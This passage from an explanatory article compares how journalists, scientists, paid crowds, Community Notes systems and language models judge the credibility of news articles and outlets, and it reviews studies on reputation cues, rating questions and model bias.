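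The panels' positions were reversed on a BBC News article, which all three journalists rated 5 and all three scientists rated 3. One journalist said the BBC brand made the article more credible. The scientists criticised its images and headline. The word "hothouse" in the headline could suggest runaway warming, which one scientist said was impossible on Earth.

The set contained only one BBC article, very probably *Climate change*, by Matt McGrath, the BBC's environment correspondent. McGrath put "Hothouse Earth" in quotation marks in the headline because the term came from the research. The Stockholm Resilience Centre also used it in the title of its press release, *Planet now at risk of heading toward 'hothouse Earth' state* (2018). Later in the article, McGrath explains that the climate might stabilise at 4 to 5 degrees above pre-industrial levels, which is not runaway warming, and quotes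 outside scientists. But the second sentence warns of "boiling hot temperatures", and many people read only the opening. The scientists on the panel were therefore partly objecting to a term that other scientists had chosen, and a different panel of climate researchers might have been more lenient.

Several other disputes concerned brief, neutral news reports of events. The journalists gave them a 5 and the scientists gave them less. In one case the gap was 1.3 points, and a scientist who gave a 3 explained, "Neutral account of incident, no insight provided." The scientist had found nothing false or biased in the article but marked it down for lacking insight, whereas a journalist can consider a short report complete without analysis. The question about credibility could be interpreted either way.

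Researchers had already described this difference between the professions. *SciLens* (2019), a project on judging the quality of science news, cites work on how journalists leave out details that matter to scientists because they consider those details dull or too hard for the public. Science news also tends to omit the caveats in the original research, even though tentative language can make a report more credible to readers.

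### Why the crowds sided with the journalists

Bhuiyan and colleagues think the journalists' criteria may explain why the crowds agreed more with them than with the scientists. Anyone can recognise a well-known outlet or a badly edited page, but few people can tell whether a climate study is sound. The journalists may have used these cues because they too lacked the scientists' knowledge of the field. This explanation is an inference from the ratings, since the crowd raters did not give reasons for them.

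The same pattern would appear if crowds and journalists both lacked specialist knowledge. Both would miss flaws that only a scientist can see, and their ratings would agree whether or not either group paid attention to the outlet. Researchers could separate the explanations by hiding the outlet's name from half of the raters. If reputation explains the agreement, the crowds should match the journalists less well when the name is hidden.

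A later study recorded the reasons of people from outside journalism. Heuer and Glassman (2024), in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, asked 23 German state politicians, who stood in for ordinary users, and 20 American journalists to think aloud while rating news websites. Each group saw three sites from its own country that outside analysts considered unreliable. The participants used 11 criteria, and the two groups' habits differed:

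| Criterion | Politicians (of 23) | Journalists (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 18 | 17 |
| Political alignment | 17 | 17 |
| Writing style | 18 | 11 |
| Authors | 9 | 18 |
| Advertisements | 20 | 4 |

Both groups mostly rated the sites as unreliable, although the politicians chose the middle of the scale more often. People can reach similar ratings for different reasons, so a crowd that matches journalists' ratings may not have used their criteria. The wide use of political alignment fits the suggestion that raters treat an outlet's leaning as a shortcut. Reputation came near the bottom of the list, but few participants had ever used the sites, and people can't rely on a reputation they don't know. Most of the outlets in the 2020 study were far more familiar. The politicians were also better educated than the public, so they are an imperfect guide to how a crowd of freelancers thinks.

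### Reputation as evidence about a single article

Bhuiyan and colleagues concede that the journalists' reliance on reputation may look like a warning sign, but defend it as a sensible starting point for non-specialists. They point out that scientists have similar preconceptions about papers from certain journals. Professional fact-checkers also look beyond the article. Heuer and Glassman describe research by Wineburg and McGrew in which fact-checkers made better and faster decisions because they left a website and checked what others said about it. Teaching this habit, known as lateral reading, improved high school students' judgments of online content.

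Reputation also tends to reflect what an outlet publishes. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, a language model sorted articles from 300 outlets into factual, mixed and misleading, with the outlets' names withheld. A simple classifier then used the totals for each outlet to reproduce Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of its factual reporting, with an accuracy of 0.90, or 0.95 when recent articles counted for more. The totals came from an average of 84 articles per outlet, so the result shows that reputation is a good guide to an outlet's output as a whole. It is much weaker evidence that reputation is a good guide to any one article, and a new outlet has no reputation.

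Labeling posts by the outlet they link to is also faster than checking their claims. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of recommendations on X, uses outlet labels because nobody has yet checked a post's claims when the platform first recommends it.

Judging articles by their outlet's reputation can miss errors in respected outlets and sound reports in disreputable ones. Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, tested this on American political news from February 2018. Two journalism doctoral students checked the claims in individual articles, and the researchers compared the results with NewsGuard's ratings of the outlets. Outlet and article labels agreed for only 51% of 662 articles. The students found false or misleading content in 12 of 76 articles from Bipartisan Report, which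 was labeled "fake", but in 32 of 79 from NewsBusters, which was labeled "real".

That 51% understates how informative reputation is. Park and colleagues sampled equal numbers of articles from trusted and distrusted outlets, and the comparison left out CNN and NPR, which count as politically central. All 44 articles from those two outlets were mostly true, and including them raises the agreement to 54%. Outlets also varied greatly within each label. At Palmer Report, which shared the "fake" label with Bipartisan Report, 47 of 63 articles contained false or misleading content. Still, about two thirds of the articles from all outlets labelled "fake" were mostly true, so the label alone was a poor basis for judging an individual article.

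An outlet's quality can also vary by subject. A newspaper with excellent political reporters may cover climate research badly. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for detecting misinformation, labels for whole outlets hide this variation. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* partly address this by combining ratings of whole outlets with ratings of individual pages, but each score still applies to the whole outlet.

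If crowd raters judge an article mostly by its outlet's reputation, a platform that wants article ratings is paying 15 people to read it and learning little that it couldn't get from an existing list of outlets. The ratings are worth their cost where they differ from that list for good reason, as the scientists' ratings did for the Daily Wire. The symposium paper mentions a similar case, in which raters found a right-leaning outlet's straightforward report on scientists' call for a "glitter ban" generally credible.

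### Choosing an expert standard

Bhuiyan and colleagues advise designers to decide which experts a crowd should match according to the type of story. They suggest the journalists' standard, which emphasizes the quality of sources, for breaking news or a report on a climate conference, and the scientists' standard for a report on scientific findings. Where journalists and scientists disagree, designers have to decide whose expertise matters more before they design the task.

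This advice fits the disputed articles. The Daily Wire and BBC stories both reported research, so the scientists' objections and approval should count for more, while the journalists could better judge a plain account of an event. But the advice also holds the crowd to the harder standard on the stories where errors about science matter most. Fifteen crowd raters matched the scientists at only about 0.7, and the authors accept that some reports of new findings may need specialists to judge their accuracy.

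A platform that followed the advice would also need someone to sort stories into reports of events and reports of findings. The journalists almost always agreed on whether an article was news or opinion, with an alpha of 0.97, but this fell to 0.71 when analysis was a third option. None of these genres separates events from findings, and the 32 news articles could include both kinds of report. The platform would need a new label and a test of whether raters could apply it.

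The 2020 panel had no science journalists, who might combine the two standards. *How trustworthy is this research?* (2022) describes how experienced science journalists assessed health studies. They looked at peer review and the type of method, but the scientist's title and affiliation also influenced them.

With three people on each panel, personal habits are also hard to separate from professional ones. The 1.67-point gap on the Daily Wire article comes from a total difference of five points between the two panels' ratings, and one or two unusually harsh journalists could account for most of it. The BBC article is stronger evidence because each panel was unanimous, but it is only one article. Bhuiyan and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between their panels could come from having so few experts.

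## What to ask raters, and how the ratings can be used on platforms and in machine learning

Raters who are asked only how credible an article is each decide for themselves what credibility means. One may give a higher rating to a famous outlet and another to a calm tone. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest asking about narrower credibility signals, chosen to match the criteria of the experts a designer wants to emulate.

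They piloted the idea by having both crowds judge four signals for each of the 50 articles. Three were about the title: how much it was clickbait, how emotional it was, and how well it represented the article. The fourth was how emotional the short summary beneath the title was. Raters could answer all four quickly, and each signal relates to one of the experts' criteria, such as emotion to Impartiality.

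The signals' correlations with the experts' ratings ranged from poor to moderate. Title representativeness correlated most strongly, but raters agreed least about it, with an alpha of 0.16 for the students and 0.19 for the freelancers. They agreed much more about the title's emotion, with alphas of 0.47 and 0.52, but emotion correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings.

A rating is a usable signal only if raters agree on it and it is related to expert judgment. If emotion is only weakly related to credibility, measuring it more precisely won't help. Averaging more ratings can overcome low agreement, but it costs more. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 15 students' ratings has a reliability of 0.93 for title emotion but only 0.74 for representativeness. Representativeness would need about 60 students to reach 0.92, the reliability that 15 students achieve on overall credibility.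 It also takes longer to judge, since raters have to read the article as well as its title.

All four signals matched the journalists better on opinion and analysis than on news. Representativeness reached a correlation of 0.6 on those two genres, but each genre had only eight articles, too few for 0.6 to be statistically significant. The broad question matched the journalists much better than any of the signals, with a correlation of 0.85 or more for 15 raters. The researchers suggest trying questions drawn from the experts' reasons, such as whether a headline is misleading, and say the approach needs more work before platforms can use it.

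### Searching for evidence before rating

Another option is to change what raters do before they answer. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate 374 articles from 1 ("not misleading at all") to 7 ("false or extremely misleading"). One group only viewed the article. A second group also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group viewed the article and reviewed links from the second group. In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article.

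Four journalists also searched for evidence and rated the articles. The researchers scored each panel by correlating its average rating with the ratings of one journalist outside the panel. A single journalist scored 0.65 and three together scored 0.73.

| Measure | No research | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
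| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

Resnick and colleagues explain the results by treating a judgment as the sum of the truth about an article, an offset shared by the rater's group, and individual noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the offset, which is why 54 workers who did no research still did worse than two journalists. Searching seems to have reduced the offset. Workers who reviewed the same links agreed with one another more, but large panels of them did worse than panels of independent searchers, probably because the shared links led them to make the same mistakes.

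The crowd's advantage over three journalists was narrow. Eighteen workers who searched scored 0.74 and beat the three journalists in only 66% of the random samples of articles that the researchers drew, while all 54 workers beat them in 97%. The searchers may also have been unusually diligent, because only 622 of 2,185 recruits qualified for the search condition, compared with 623 of 1,530 for the condition without research.

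The experiment had no panel of scientists, so it doesn't show whether searching would help a crowd match their ratings. It might help with some stories, since one expert in the 2020 study linked to Climate Feedback's review of an article, and a crowd rater who searched could have found the same page. Resnick and colleagues offered $1 for each rating with research, so 16 ratings would cost $16 an article, about a third of what 15 crowd raters cost in the 2020 study.

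The wording of the question may matter too. In pilot tests, asking people how misleading they found an article helped them consider its overall effect. That question might also have avoided some of the experts' disputes over brief news reports, since a report can lack insight without misleading anyone.

The number of points on the scale seems to matter less. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) compared different scales for judging statements and found no effect on the quality of the answers. Individual workers agreed little with one another, but their combined answers correlated well with those of expert fact-checkers once the researchers merged some levels of the scale. *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano's doctoral thesis (2023, final version 2025), also covers work in which people judged seven dimensions of truthfulness. The separate answers made the judgments easier to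 interpret and helped software predict whether a statement was true. Adding a well-chosen question therefore looks more useful than adding points to a scale.

### Community Notes on X and Meta

The best-known crowd systems on social media collect ratings of notes about posts, rather than credibility ratings of articles. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, which add context or corrections to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta replaced its outside fact-checking programme in the United States with a similar system, as Mantzarlis (2026) recounts in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*.

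*Birdwatch* (2022), a paper on the X system under its original name, calls this kind of selection a bridging algorithm. In simplified form, the software models user u's rating of note n as

rating = m + a_u + b_n + (v_u × v_n).

Here m is the overall average and a_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The software estimates v_u and v_n, the viewpoints of the user and the note, from patterns in the ratings. The remaining term, b_n, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and a note needs a high b_n to appear.

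Suppose 90% of left-leaning users and 20% of right-leaning users find note A helpful, while 60% of each group find note B helpful. If four fifths of the raters lean left, A wins a simple vote by 76% to 60%, but the bridging rule favours B.

Neither note necessarily matches an expert's judgment. Resnick and colleagues divide a group's offset into ideological bias and imperfect expertise, and bridging corrects only for the bias. If people on the left and right both miss a flaw in a climate study, they can agree on a note that leaves it out. A correct note can also fail because one side rejects it, and that risk is high on a topic as divisive as climate.

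Evidence from 2026 suggests that the main weakness of these systems is how few false posts get a note. X failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the US midterm elections that NewsGuard examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes covered 3% of the posts on Instagram that one fact-checking website had debunked.

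X publishes only around 10% of the notes its contributors write, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Meta's more than 1.4 million contributors in the United States have produced only slightly more than 50,000 published notes in a year and a half, or 0.036 each. Mündges warns that contributors may lose interest if their notes never appear.

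These figures don't measure whether the published notes are right. A false post may lack a note because nobody wrote one or because raters disagreed about it, but the paid raters in the 2020 study rated every article on their list. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and suggested that its work with traditional fact-checkers could end, as Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*.

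### Crowd ratings as training data

A platform could also use crowd ratings to train software that rates articles no person has read. The software would learn the crowd's standard, so even if it predicted the average of 15 crowd raters perfectly, its ratings would still match the scientists' at only about 0.7.

Averages also hide disagreement. An article gets the label 3 whether every rater gives it a 3 or half give it a 1 and half a 5. Developers who keep the individual ratings can train software to predict their spread as well as their average. Resnick and colleagues point to research on content moderation that tries to predict how different demographic groups would rate the same item.

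A model can also learn to recognise outlets rather than credible articles, especially if the raters relied on reputation. The 50 articles came from only 30 websites. If a developer trains a model on some of the New York Times articles and tests it on the others, the model can score well by recognising the newspaper. Developers can prevent this by keeping all of an outlet's articles in the same set, whether for training or testing. Even then, 50 articles are better suited to testing a model than to training one.

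### Language models as credibility raters

Language models can rate news sites without training on crowd ratings. For *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models the web address of a news site and asked them to rate its credibility from 0 to 1. The 2025 version covers 7,523 sites and nine models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4, o1-mini, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and two Gemini models.

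The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. The models share much of their error, as the two crowds did. At those correlations, averaging all nine models would raise the correlation with the experts to only about 0.55. Five of the nine mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Yang and Menczer also found a liberal bias in every model's default ratings.

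Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 outlets' homepages. Yang and Menczer had also tested three of these models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the largest Llama 3.1. The other three were Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Each model recognised between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also classified about a third of the reliable ones as unreliable. The models misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets.

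Much of this performance did not depend on the homepage. GPT-4o mini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.79 with the homepage text and 0.77 with only the web address. Gemini's fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The models had evidently learned a good deal about the outlets' reputations in training.

Loru and colleagues also had 50 non-experts evaluate Italian news sites using the same steps as a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both could evaluate, the non-experts' verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. The system recognised the unreliable sites but rejected 77% of those that people considered reliable.

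Both people and the model put factual accuracy first. After that, the model gave weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, which people rarely considered, while people paid more attention to language and writing style. The contrast with the 2020 study, where crowds matched journalists closely, is partly due to the task, because NewsGuard's standard includes ownership and corrections policies, which readers can easily overlook when judging what a site publishes.

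A later study found much closer agreement between models and experts. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B on 47 American and German outlets. For the 27 American outlets, the models' credibility ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.80 to 0.84, but with the public's at no more than 0.26. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks therefore can't use these models in place of a crowd.

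The models' training data may also have included the experts' ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check or another of the study's sources was named in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations and occasionally in Llama's. If a model is repeating published ratings, its agreement with them is no evidence that it could judge an unfamiliar outlet or a new article.

### Outlet against evidence

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, separated reputation from content by showing models screenshots of news articles and changing the outlet name at the top of the page. They used four outlets with high credibility, such as Reuters, and four with low credibility, such as the National Enquirer. Each article had two versions with the same basic facts, one well sourced and one with warning signs such as anonymous sources and sensational wording.

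In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the outlet affected credibility judgments about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence did. On average, it judged poorly sourced articles credible under a respected outlet's name and well-sourced articles not credible under a disreputable one's. The outlet outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models tested. All seven were small open models that can read images.

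Liao and Cao's main question favoured this result because it asked whether the page was a credible, trustworthy news source, and an outlet's record is relevant to that. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the same model's answers depended on the content and hardly at all on the outlet. An instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet also reduced the effect by 89%. Bhuiyan and colleagues' case for narrow questions may apply to models as well as people, and a model can answer several such questions about each article at little extra cost.

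Newer models had overtaken all those in these studies by late 2026, so the accuracy figures may be out of date, but newer models may still rely on reputation. Liao and Cao found that larger models generally distinguished more sharply between outlets. They also cite a study of twelve language models in which preferences for particular sources grew with model size and persisted even when the models were explicitly told to ignore them.

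### Models that imitate particular raters

Developers have also tried to recreate a crowd by giving a model the profiles of different people. In *Impersonating the crowd*, La Barbera, Lunardi and colleagues (2025) gave models the demographic details of real crowd workers and had the models judge political statements as those workers. Some models agreed moderately with the crowd, but the imitation was inconsistent and often reinforced systematic biases. *Persuasion at Play* (2025) found a correlation of 0.41 between how often simulated and real demographic groups judged information correctly, but it had only four human participants from each group.

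Mitra has worked on the same problem in judgments of offensive language. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Alipour, Sen, Samory and Mitra, 2025) examines whether models' judgments match those of some demographic groups more than others. Factors such as text difficulty and annotator sensitivity explained more of the variation than demographic traits did. A model that seems to match one group best may therefore only be doing well on the texts that group happened to rate.

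According to the University of Washington page, Mitra's work since 2020 also includes audits of the algorithms behind online platforms and NudgeCred, a system that nudges people's judgments while leaving the choice to them. In 2025 Mitra won a five-year, $649,971 grant from the US National Science Foundation to study how language models affect people who verify information for a living. According to Nielsen (2025), in *Project to help information workers navigate new threats*, the project will develop tools that help journalists, fact-checkers and content moderators find situations where a model produces false information.
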